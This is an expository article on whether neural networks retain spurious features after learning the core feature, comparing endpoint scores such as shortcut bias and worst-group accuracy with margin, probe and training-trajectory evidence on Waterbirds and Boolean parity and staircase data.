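# Do neural networks keep spurious features after learning the core feature? Endpoint measures and training-trajectory evidence

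## Core features, spurious features and what it means for one to persist

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The core feature is the property that determines the label, even when the data change. A spurious feature that is easier to learn than the core feature is also called a shortcut, and neural networks often learn it first. It is hard to say what happens to the spurious feature once the network has learned the core feature, partly because "the network still has it" can mean several things.

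The usual image example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on this dataset in the standard way. It classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

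*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a Boolean example that is simpler still. The inputs are strings of bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two bits, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third bit, x₃, agrees with the label in most training examples, and the remaining bits are noise. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label, so a network has to combine them, whereas it can use x₃ by itself.

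### Groups and the majority share

The majority group contains the examples on which the two features agree: waterbirds over water, landbirds over land, and bit strings with x₃ = y. The remaining examples form the minority group. The majority share, p, is the fraction of training examples in the majority group, and is 0.95 for Waterbirds. At p = 0.5 the spurious feature gives no information about the label, and at p = 1 no training example distinguishes it from the core feature. In the Boolean example, the correlation between x₃ and the label is 2p − 1, or 0.8 when p is 0.9.

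Two papers that study the same general kind of Boolean data define λ in opposite ways. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, use λ for the majority share, while LaBonte and Muthukumar use it for the minority share, so in their paper a lower λ means a stronger correlation. A run at λ = 0.9 in the first paper therefore has the same mix of examples as a run at λ = 0.1 in the second, with a majority share of p = 0.9. Both papers use the letter p for the number of neurons, but there is precedent for using it for the majority share. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, call the majority share p_maj, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call it p.

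### What training does

A two-layer network is about the smallest model in which all of this can happen. It forms several weighted sums of the input x, sets the negative ones to zero, and adds up the results with a second set of weights:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

Neuron j has an input weight vector wⱼ and a single output weight aⱼ. The values max(0, wⱼ·x) are the network's internal activations, and the weights aⱼ make up its last layer. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

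The margin of an example is γ = y·f(x). It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss, which is the same as cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−γ)), though some papers multiply it by a constant. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step. Each example's contribution to the step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ), which is one half at a margin of zero, about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and below 0.001 at a margin of 7. An example with a large positive margin therefore has almost no effect on further training.

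In both Boolean papers, every batch contains new examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. Waterbirds has a fixed training set with 56 waterbirds on land, which a network can classify correctly by memorising them. Sagawa and colleagues use this to explain perfect training accuracy alongside poor test accuracy on the minority group. Perfect training accuracy on a finite image dataset is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the core feature.

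A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a network's activations to predict some property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the formula as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the numbers to fit, and g turns the result into a prediction. Last-layer retraining similarly fits a linear classifier to the final activations, but it predicts the label, whereas a probe for the spurious feature predicts the background (or x₃).

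### Four senses of "persists"

A small hand-built network illustrates the different senses. LaBonte and Muthukumar give a four-neuron network whose output simplifies to ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), which equals the XOR label on every input. Subtracting the output of one additional neuron, max(0, −x₃), from that of another, max(0, x₃), gives x₃. If the combined network outputs C times the XOR term plus S times x₃, then C is the core margin and S is the spurious margin. Majority examples have margin C + S, and minority examples have margin C − S.

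The strongest claim is that the network's decisions still follow the spurious feature. With C = 1 and S = 3 they do, since minority examples have margin −2 and the predicted class is always x₃. Qiu and colleagues measure this by averaging the product of the predicted class and the feature over data with equal numbers of majority and minority examples. For this network the average is 1 for the spurious feature and 0 for the core feature.

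A weaker claim is that the spurious feature still adds to the margin. If C = 5 and S = 2, majority examples have margin 7 and minority examples have margin 3. The network classifies all of them correctly, so the decision measure gives 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one, as it would if x₃ had no effect. But half the difference between the two groups' margins is 2, which equals S.

Decodability is an even weaker form of persistence, meaning that a linear probe can recover the spurious feature from the activations. Setting the output weights of the two x₃ neurons to zero makes the margin 5 for every example and removes x₃'s influence on the output. The two neurons still respond to x₃, however, so a probe recovers it perfectly. Qiu and colleagues test decodability by refitting the last layer to predict the spurious feature on balanced data.

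However, decoding a feature with a probe does not show that the model depends on it, as the survey cautions. Sentence-encoding experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks incidentally encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. Experiments in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) recovered features from untrained networks and found that training only partly suppressed the irrelevant ones. A trained network's decodability score therefore needs to be compared with that of an untrained network.

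The last claim concerns the weights: the neurons that came to carry the spurious feature keep the weights they learned for it. On bit strings this is easy to check, because each input weight belongs to a known bit. LaBonte and Muthukumar split every neuron's input weights into a part along the XOR signal, a part along x₃ and the rest, and follow the size of each. In a photograph no single pixel weight belongs to "background", so the check has no equally direct form. Nor is it a foregone conclusion that unneeded weights stay put. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes a result in which SGD on small batches can shrink first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs, an effect that gradient descent on the full dataset produces only with an explicit penalty. (A spurious feature isn't irrelevant in that sense, since it does predict the label in training, so the result may not carry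 over.)

| Network | Margin on majority / minority | Decisions follow x₃ | x₃ adds to the margin | Probe recovers x₃ | x₃ neurons keep their weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, S = 3 | 4 / −2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C = 5, S = 2 | 7 / 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C = 5, output weights of the x₃ neurons set to zero | 5 / 5 | no | no | yes | input weights only |
| Wide network before training | near 0 / near 0 | no | no | usually | none have formed |

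If a network's decisions follow x₃, then x₃ must contribute to the output, and if x₃ contributes to the output, some activations must carry it. But activations can carry x₃ without it contributing to the output, and x₃ can contribute to the output without changing the decisions. These distinctions matter because papers that report persistence don't all mean the same thing by it. LaBonte and Muthukumar base their claim that the spurious feature is not forgotten on the size of the weights in simulations, while Qiu and colleagues rely on both probe results and weights. Neither result implies that the predicted classes still follow the spurious feature, and accuracy on the minority group could be perfect in both cases.

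### Whether the spurious feature adds information

The word "spurious" is also ambiguous. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no unified definition of a shortcut feature and sort the existing definitions into three groups: features that fail when the data distribution shifts, features whose link to the label is not causal, and features that small adversarial changes to the input can break. The causal sense is the older one in statistics. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and nighttime light, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. That correlation is spurious in the causal sense but stable enough to be useful. The Waterbirds background is a problem because it stops being a reliable predictor of the label,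 whatever its causal status.

The meaning of "shortcut" also varies. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a spurious correlation as a property of the data, and a shortcut as something that exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. By that definition, the network with C = 5 and S = 2 has no shortcut, at least in its decisions, although x₃ still changes every margin by 2.

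Studies also differ in whether the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature doesn't, and this difference matters most for the question of persistence. In most of the studies that follow training over time, the spurious feature adds no information because the core feature completely determines the label. Li and colleagues build this into their definition, under which two inputs share a core feature value exactly when they share a label. The same holds for the XOR data and for the Boolean data of Qiu and colleagues. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) has a related condition, that the label is independent of the spurious feature given the core feature.

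Nagarajan and colleagues adopted the requirement deliberately, as the most important of five constraints on what they call easy-to-learn tasks, because it rules out the cheap explanation that a network uses the spurious feature for want of anything better. Their simplest case has one core number, equal to the label, and one spurious number that matches it with probability p. The classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin gives the spurious number no weight at all, for any p below 1. An ideal classifier would ignore it, in other words. (A linear classifier that gradient descent has trained for a finite time does give it some weight, even here.)

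Other definitions require the opposite. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, call a feature spurious only if it meets two conditions:

- in training, the label still depends on the spurious feature once the core feature is known;
- in deployment, it no longer does.

By this definition, x₃ in the XOR data is not a spurious feature, because it fails the training condition. The synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues fit that condition better. Both features in those data are noisy, and in the default setting the core feature has a hundred times the noise variance of the spurious one. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) quantifies the difference by measuring the information about the label that one feature has and the other lacks. For the spurious feature, this quantity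 is zero whenever the core feature fully determines the label.

Persistence is puzzling only when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Suppose the core feature points to the right label 90% of the time and the spurious feature 95% of the time, with independent errors and equally common classes. When they disagree, the core feature favours its label by odds of 9 to 1 and the spurious feature favours the other by 19 to 1. The best decision is then to follow the spurious feature, so a network that keeps relying on it is not making a mistake, given its training data. If the core feature is right 100% of the time, its odds become infinite and the spurious feature should have no influence. Even then, the spurious feature adds information for a half-trained network, because the network has not yet fully learned the core feature.

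### The older picture

The idea that networks learn easy features first is fairly old, and there is decent evidence for it. Theoretical work on linear networks found that they first learn the input features that account for most of the variance. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) reports that in an image network, simple features dominate early in training and complex ones emerge gradually. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, explanations of spurious reliance around 2020 used this "simplicity bias" to argue that gradient descent favors the spurious feature because it is simpler.

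According to Qiu and colleagues, several popular methods for removing bias implicitly assume that learning has two clearly separate stages, in which the network learns the spurious feature and then moves on to the core one. Training curves can appear to show this separation. On Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious feature, Li and colleagues saw the network learn colour rapidly at the start, with the digit becoming dominant only later. But the core feature can become dominant without replacing the spurious one, as in the six-neuron network with C = 5 and S = 2, where the spurious margin remains.

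## Scoring a finished network against an optimal classifier, and what the score can miss

To find out whether a network relies on a spurious feature, researchers usually train it to the end and then score its decisions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the best possible classifier's reliance on the feature from the trained network's reliance on the same data, so reliance counts as a fault only where the data don't justify it. Such a score is a static divergence measure, which means it measures how far one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training) is from a reference classifier. It is good at detecting over-reliance, but a score of zero does not show that the network has dropped the spurious feature.

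### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They call a feature a "shortcut" if it is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

Their synthetic data let them change each property separately. Every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Within each class the two numbers follow a joint Gaussian distribution with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variances of 1 and covariance σ. The best guess at the label from one feature alone is that feature's sign, so the predictivity of feature i is

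ρᵢ = Pr(y = sign(zᵢ))

and it increases with μᵢ. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplification α_s controls how large the shortcut is in the input, so raising it makes the shortcut more available and leaves its predictivity unchanged. Hermann and colleagues also vary availability by nesting, which means passing a feature through a random network of nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. A learner then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

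In the XOR data the core feature determines the label, but here it is wrong for 10% of examples. The noise in the two features is also correlated, with σ = 0.6 in the main experiments. The best possible classifier therefore uses both features. It takes the sign of a weighted sum in which the shortcut's weight is proportional to μ_s − σμ_c and the core feature's weight to μ_c − σμ_s. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the shortcut gets about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. If the shortcut's predictivity falls below about 0.78, its best weight is negative, because the shortcut is then more useful for cancelling the noise in the core feature than as evidence about the label. A network that ignored the shortcut would be less accurate than possible on these data, so the score needs a reference classifier. Hermann and colleagues fit theirs by linear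 discriminant analysis, the standard method for separating two Gaussian classes with a straight boundary.

### The reliance formula

The score itself is

shortcut bias = reliance(model) − reliance(optimal)

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues lay out 900 probe points in a 30-by-30 grid that runs from −3μ to +3μ along each feature. They record the predicted class ŷ at every point and compute

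reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,i)| − |Σᵢ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,i)| )

where n is the number of probes. The first sum is large when the decisions line up with the sign of the shortcut, and the second when they line up with the sign of the core feature. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of +1, one that uses only the core feature has −1, and one that uses both equally has 0.

Neither the main text nor the appendix on this measure specifies how ŷ is coded, and the formula depends on the coding. The factor of 2 and the stated range of −1 to +1 are both consistent with decisions coded as 0 and 1. With that coding, a classifier that always follows the shortcut has a first sum of n/2 and a second sum of 0, which gives a reliance of 1. If decisions were coded as −1 and +1, its reliance would be 2. The paper gives the same range for the bias, but the bias is the difference between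 two such scores, so it could in principle reach 2 if the network followed only the shortcut and the optimal classifier followed only the core feature.

The meaning of zero bias also depends on the data. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.7. A network that ignored the shortcut would have a bias of about −0.3, while one with zero bias would rely on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

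### What Hermann and colleagues found

Each synthetic dataset had 3,200 training examples and 1,000 validation examples. The default network had eight layers of 128 units and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with a squared-error loss. The main results are averages over 10 runs.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. With a large enough gap in availability, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Changing σ from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 did not alter the pattern.

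Hermann and colleagues found that depth increased the bias when they varied only the size of the network, using a shortcut with predictivity 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification. With equal predictivities and an amplification ratio of 32, networks with ReLU units (the kind in the two-layer network above) or tanh units had a larger bias than linear ones. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

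An image version of the experiment replaced the two numbers with a coloured circle and a coloured square. The circle's colour was the shortcut, the square's colour was the core feature, and the circle's size in pixels set the shortcut's availability. ResNet-18, a standard image network, became more biased as the circle grew from one to five times its base area. At four times the base area, it favoured the circle's colour even when that was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why image networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

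Hermann and colleagues then tested photographs, holding the predictivity of the bird in Waterbirds at 0.99 while varying that of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. A dataset of celebrity faces gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature. In further Waterbirds experiments, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all raised accuracy on conflicting images. These manipulations are probably the best evidence that availability itself matters on real images, because they change the image without changing the features' correlation with the label.

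The theoretical part of the paper uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Hermann and colleagues change the scale of one feature and calculate how strongly the network's output function responds, which they call its sensitivity to that feature. A two-layer linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. In a two-layer ReLU network the sensitivities agree for the first eight derivatives and first differ at the ninth, where the difference has the sign of

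a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

with a₁ and a₂ as the amplifications. The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and class mean. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, a shortcut would need only about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification to have the larger product. That figure is not a forecast for trained networks, since the proof assumes very little noise and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Moreover, as Li and colleagues point out, the neural tangent kernel treats a network's features as frozen, so a theory built on it can't describe a feature that a network gradually learns or loses.

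### A score of zero with the spurious feature retained

Suppose now that the core feature does determine the label, and that both features take only the values +1 and −1. Consider a network with the output

f(x) = 3·core + 1.165·spurious

For a majority share of p = 0.9 and a core margin of 3, a spurious margin of 1.165 gives the lowest average logistic loss. Majority examples then have margin 3 + 1.165 = 4.165, and minority examples have margin 3 − 1.165 = 1.835. Both are positive, so every decision follows the core feature and the reliance is −1. An optimal classifier also follows the core feature, so its reliance is the same and the shortcut bias is exactly 0.

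A network with the output 3·core and no spurious term gets the same score but assigns different probabilities. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.953 on every example, whereas the network with the spurious term gives it about 0.985 on the majority group and 0.862 on the minority group.

The difference affects the networks' decisions when the core feature is weaker, as it might be in a photograph of a partly hidden bird. If the core signal falls to a third of its strength, the first network's output becomes 1·core + 1.165·spurious. Minority examples then have margin −0.165, so the network misclassifies all of them. The network without a spurious term has margin 1 on every example and classifies them all correctly. The first network misclassifies minority examples whenever the core signal drops below 39% of full strength, because 1.165 is 39% of 3.

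The score of exactly zero depends on the features having only two values. The 900-point grid of Hermann and colleagues includes many points where the core feature is weak and the spurious one is strong. If the grid covers the same range for both features and the reference classifier uses only the core feature, the network with the 1.165 term classifies 88 of the 900 points against the core feature, and its bias is about +0.39. Their score would therefore detect the retained spurious feature on data like theirs. How much a spurious margin affects any decision-based score depends on how many test inputs have a weak core feature.

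Hermann and colleagues use the score to measure over-reliance when the core feature is noisy, and they make no claim about whether networks retain a feature after they stop needing it. Their main findings are biases above zero, which the example gives no reason to doubt. The example matters if a score of zero is taken as evidence that a network has forgotten a feature.

### Other scores built on decisions

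Another score called shortcut bias, defined by Li and colleagues, has the same limit. It uses two sets of input pairs. In one set, the shortcut differs and the core feature is the same. In the other, the core feature differs and the shortcut is the same. For each set, they take the fraction of pairs in which the network gives both inputs the same class and subtract the fraction in which the inputs share a label. The bias is half the difference between the two results. A network that always follows the shortcut scores 1. The network with the 1.165 term scores 0 because it gives two inputs the same class exactly when they share a label.

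*Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) scores networks that learn one task after another. The score is the drop in accuracy when a mask hides a cue in the test images, minus the same drop for a network trained from scratch. Masking the spurious feature in the worked example would reduce the output to 3·core and leave every decision unchanged, so the drop in accuracy would be zero too.

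By far the most common endpoint score, however, is worst-group accuracy. *NeuronTune* (2025) gives the usual definition. A group g contains all test examples with a particular combination of class and spurious attribute, and the score is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst:

WGA = min over g of Acc(f, D_g)

Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for their standard network on Waterbirds, meaning its lowest accuracy across the dataset's four groups. This measure shows low accuracy on a small group that a high average could hide. Computing it requires group labels but no optimal classifier. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that, on the XOR data, a predictor that outputs x₃ has an accuracy of 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group, so its worst-group accuracy is 0.

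Qiu and colleagues measure the correlation between a network's decisions and the core feature. They note that this correlation is the network's mean accuracy across groups on a different scale, and that it closely matches worst-group accuracy on their symmetrical data. Both measures can therefore miss a spurious term that doesn't change any decisions. In the worked example, worst-group accuracy is 100% with or without the spurious term. If the core signal fell to a third of its strength, worst-group accuracy would drop to 0% with the term and stay at 100% without it.

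| Measure at one checkpoint | 3·core | 3·core + 1.165·spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut bias, two-valued features | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut bias, 900-point grid | 0 | 0.39 |
| Pair-based bias of Li and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in accuracy when a mask hides the cue | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of the correct class, majority / minority | 0.953 / 0.953 | 0.985 / 0.862 |
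| Half the margin difference between groups | 0 | 1.165 |

In real test sets, the strength of the core feature varies from one image to the next. If it varied evenly between zero and full strength, the network with the spurious term would misclassify about 39% of minority examples, and worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem. But whether it does depends on which examples are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested several debiasing methods on a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of bird species in the minority group. One of them, PDE, had scored slightly above the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show whether a drop like this comes from a leftover spurious margin or from a network that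 learned the original species well and the new ones badly.

Worst-group accuracy also has to be measured on images the network was not trained on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found networks that were often perfect on minority groups in the training set but consistently poor on the same groups in validation and test data. The high training accuracy reflected overfitting, as with the memorised waterbirds on land.

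Models with similar scores can also differ in what they rely on. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two image classifiers, a ResNet and a model called SWAG, on a task involving glasses. Both had strong accuracy, but they relied on different features and on quite distinct spurious patterns. The paper also notes that when a classifier performs poorly, as on fine-grained dog breeds, its errors often come from underfitting or from confusion between similar classes. Poor accuracy on a group is therefore not enough to show that a spurious feature is responsible.

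### Reading margins and activations instead

A researcher can avoid much of this with a single checkpoint by measuring more than the network's decisions. In the worked example, half the difference between the two groups' margins recovers 1.165 exactly. Comparing the groups' average confidence or average loss would also expose the spurious term.

Margins are safer than probabilities for this purpose because probabilities flatten out near 1. With a core margin of 10 and a spurious margin of 3, the network's confidence exceeds 0.999 on both groups and the gap between them is below 0.001, even though the spurious margin is more than twice as large as in the worked example.

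Margins can also be measured indirectly by perturbing the input and checking whether the decision changes. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) takes a fully trained model, applies a fixed perturbation to each training image and records whether the predicted label changes. The procedure needs two forward passes per image and no group labels. Examples close to the decision boundary flip more easily, so the test detects differences that don't show up in the original decisions. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. This is fairly strong evidence that a finished network contains usable information, beyond its predicted classes, about which examples fit the spurious correlation.

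Activations need a separate test. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* is the clearest example of one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) trains one network on clean data and another on data with an artificial shortcut, such as a background that matches the class. Each network consists of a feature extractor and a classifier on top. The paper then fits a new classifier on clean data to the features of the shortcut-trained network, which gives an intermediate case between the two. The extra error of the shortcut-trained network splits into two parts:

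- the improvement from replacing its classifier, which measures how much the old classifier amplified the spurious feature;
- the error that remains above the clean network's, which measures how much core information is missing from the features themselves.

Two corresponding terms measure how much the network encodes the spurious feature and how much it underuses the core feature. They can reveal a network that still encodes a spurious feature even though its classifier makes little use of it.

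Evidence that a network encodes a cue does not show that the network uses it, so *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tests reliance by replacing the activations that support the cue and checking whether this still has the same effect as removing the cue from the input. A single score per layer would not have shown that, in some middle layers, the cue's trace had become less concentrated in one part of the image while its original location still controlled the prediction.

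### One checkpoint or many

All of these measures apply to a network at one moment, so even better measurements at that moment would not show how the network changed during training. Suppose a training run ends with a core margin of 3 and a spurious margin of 1.165. The spurious margin may have reached that value early and stayed there. It may also have peaked at 2.5 and still be falling, in which case more training would remove it, or it may be rising. The final weights, and any score calculated from them, are the same in every case. A successful probe at the end of training is also ambiguous, because probes can succeed on untrained networks.

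Two terms in these papers can be mistaken for descriptions of change during training. The localization paper uses "core feature forgetting" for core information that is missing from the shortcut-trained network's features. But it compares two separately trained networks, so the shortcut-trained network may never have learned that information. The trajectories in *Inference Dynamics* run from layer to layer as a network processes an image, not from one stage of training to the next.

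The score can also depend on which checkpoint researchers select. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* describes choosing both the hyperparameters and the stopping point by the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, following earlier work. This is a sensible way to get a good classifier, but it gives the score at a run's most favourable point, which may come well before the spurious margin has settled. In the circle-and-square experiments, Hermann and colleagues likewise kept the network from whichever of the 100 epochs had the best validation accuracy.

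Timing could also affect how to interpret the finding about depth. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias after 100 epochs, which is 5,000 updates with 3,200 examples and batches of 64. They might have settled on a more biased solution, or they might have been slower to move away from the shortcut, and the final scores fit both explanations. The paper's argument doesn't depend on which is right, since a network that is biased after a normal amount of training is biased for practical purposes. But the two explanations differ on whether longer training would reduce the bias.

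Nobody seems to have published this objection to static divergence measures in full, though others have made parts of it. Qiu and colleagues complain that studies of spurious correlations mostly look at final performance and neglect the dynamics of learning. Li and colleagues write that early work by Hermann and colleagues showed that models rely on shortcuts at initialization, but "did not examine their subsequent dynamics". The description isn't quite right, because Hermann and colleagues scored networks after training. Neither group of critics separates the question of when to measure a network from the question of what to measure, whether decisions, margins or activations.

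The two need separating because following a decision-based score through training can be just as misleading as taking it once. Imagine a run in which the spurious margin reaches 1.165 early and never changes, while the core margin keeps growing:

| Core margin | Spurious margin | Shortcut bias, two-valued features | Shortcut bias, 900-point grid | Confidence gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
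| 0.5 | 1.165 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.165 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1.165 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

On two-valued features, the bias drops from its maximum to zero as soon as the core margin passes 1.165, so a plot of it would look as if the network had abandoned one feature for another. The grid version also falls, because a decision depends only on the ratio of the two margins, but it falls more gradually. The gap in confidence shrinks towards zero as well. None of these curves shows whether the spurious feature is fading or staying the same size while the core feature grows.

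Trajectory analysis, which follows the same quantities over many checkpoints of one run, can settle the matter if it tracks the two margins separately. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) does this by splitting the output into a part due to the core feature and a part due to the spurious one. The spurious part converged much faster. The paper also proves, for a simplified model with a fixed kernel, that the spurious margin initially grows faster than the core margin when

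β^s(2p − 1) > β^c

where β^s and β^c are the strengths of the two features. (The paper writes α where p stands here.) It goes on to infer that the effect of the spurious component will be evident throughout training. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it concerns only the initial growth rates, and a margin that grows quickly at first could still shrink once the core margin catches up.

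## Training runs on Boolean data in which the spurious feature stays

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a spurious feature fades after a network learns the core feature. They trained small networks on strings of bits, where they could set the difficulty of each feature and the strength of the correlation separately, and they measured both features after every epoch. The networks kept the spurious feature after learning the core one when the majority share was high, but gradually lost it when the share was about 0.6.

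### Parity and staircase functions

Each feature in these data is a function of several bits, with an output of +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies its bits together, so the parity of degree 3 is x₁x₂x₃. A staircase function adds up products of increasing length, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and outputs the sign of the sum, counting a sum of zero as positive. With three bits, the two functions look like this:

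| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Parity | Staircase sum | Staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 3 | + |
| + | + | − | − | 1 | + |
| + | − | + | − | −1 | − |
| + | − | − | + | 1 | + |
| − | + | + | − | −3 | − |
| − | + | − | + | −1 | − |
| − | − | + | + | 1 | + |
| − | − | − | − | −1 | − |

The first bit alone matches the staircase in six of the eight rows. A network can therefore start with x₁, improve by adding x₁x₂ and continue from there, which produces the steps in the training curve that give the staircase its name. With parity, a partial solution is no better than chance. Each single bit matches it in four of the eight rows, as does the product of any two bits. Even nine of the ten bits in a degree-10 parity predict it only at chance.

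Degree controls difficulty because a parity learner has to find the complete set of relevant bits. The parity experiments use 20-bit strings, which have 4,845 sets of four bits and 184,756 sets of ten. The computation needed to learn a parity by gradient descent grows exponentially with its degree, while the computation for a staircase grows only polynomially. Orange's *Learning High-Dimensional Parity Functions with Product Networks using Gradient Descent* likewise describes parities as notoriously hard for standard networks, and avoids the difficulty by using sparse inputs and a product-based architecture.

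Hermann and colleagues made a shortcut easier by enlarging it in the input or nesting it less deeply. In the Boolean data, every bit has the same size, and the spurious feature is easier only because it takes less computation. The XOR data of LaBonte and Muthukumar are the smallest case of this design, where the core feature is a degree-2 parity (up to sign) and the spurious feature is a single bit.

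### How the dataset mixes agreement and disagreement

Each string contains core bits, spurious bits and noise bits. The label is the core function of the core bits. With probability p, the generator draws a string at random from those on which the core and spurious functions agree, and otherwise it draws from those on which they disagree. At p = 0.9, this is the same as forcing agreement in 80% of the examples and leaving the other 20% random. Half of the random examples agree by chance, which brings the total to 90%.

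As long as both functions are balanced between +1 and −1, the core bits and the spurious bits each look like coin flips on their own, and the correlation exists only between the two blocks. With a spurious parity of degree 4, any three of its bits have zero correlation with the label, while the product of all four has the full correlation of 2p − 1, so a network gains nothing from finding only part of the parity. With a spurious staircase, a network does gain from finding part of the feature, because the first spurious bit already has some correlation with the label.

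(The balance is imperfect in the main staircase experiment. Its core function has degree 14, and even degrees allow sums of zero, so by the definition above about 60% of the labels are +1. A network that always answered +1 would have a core correlation of about 0.21 on these data. This doesn't affect the question of persistence much.)

### The network and the two measurements

The standard network had two layers and 100 neurons. Qiu and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy loss and SGD on batches of 64 strings, using a learning rate of 0.0001, momentum of 0.5 and no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights). Each epoch used 10,000 newly drawn strings, or about 156 updates.

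Their first measurement is the correlation between the network's decisions and each feature on uniformly random strings. This equals twice the fraction of decisions that match the feature, minus 1, so a core correlation of 0.95 means that 97.5% match the core feature.

The spurious curve has to fall once the network learns the core feature well enough, whatever happens to the spurious neurons. The two features disagree on half of the random strings, and on those strings a decision that matches one feature misses the other. The two correlations therefore can't add up to more than 1, so a core correlation of 0.95 limits the spurious correlation to 0.05.

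The second measurement, decoded correlation, has no such limit. At the end of each epoch, Qiu and colleagues recorded the final activations on up to 2,000 balanced examples, fitted separate logistic regressions to predict the core and the spurious feature, and tested them on up to 2,000 other examples. Since each feature has its own refitted last layer, both decoded correlations can reach 1 in the same network.

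An untrained network is unlikely to produce a high decoded correlation with a parity. A hundred randomly initialised neurons can account, on average, for at most about 2% of the variance of a particular four-bit parity, because there are 4,845 such parities and only 100 activations. For staircases, the correlation is weaker evidence of training, because a probe can recover a single bit from almost any network of this width, and the first bit alone has a correlation of 0.31 with the degree-7 staircase.

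### Slower learning of the core feature

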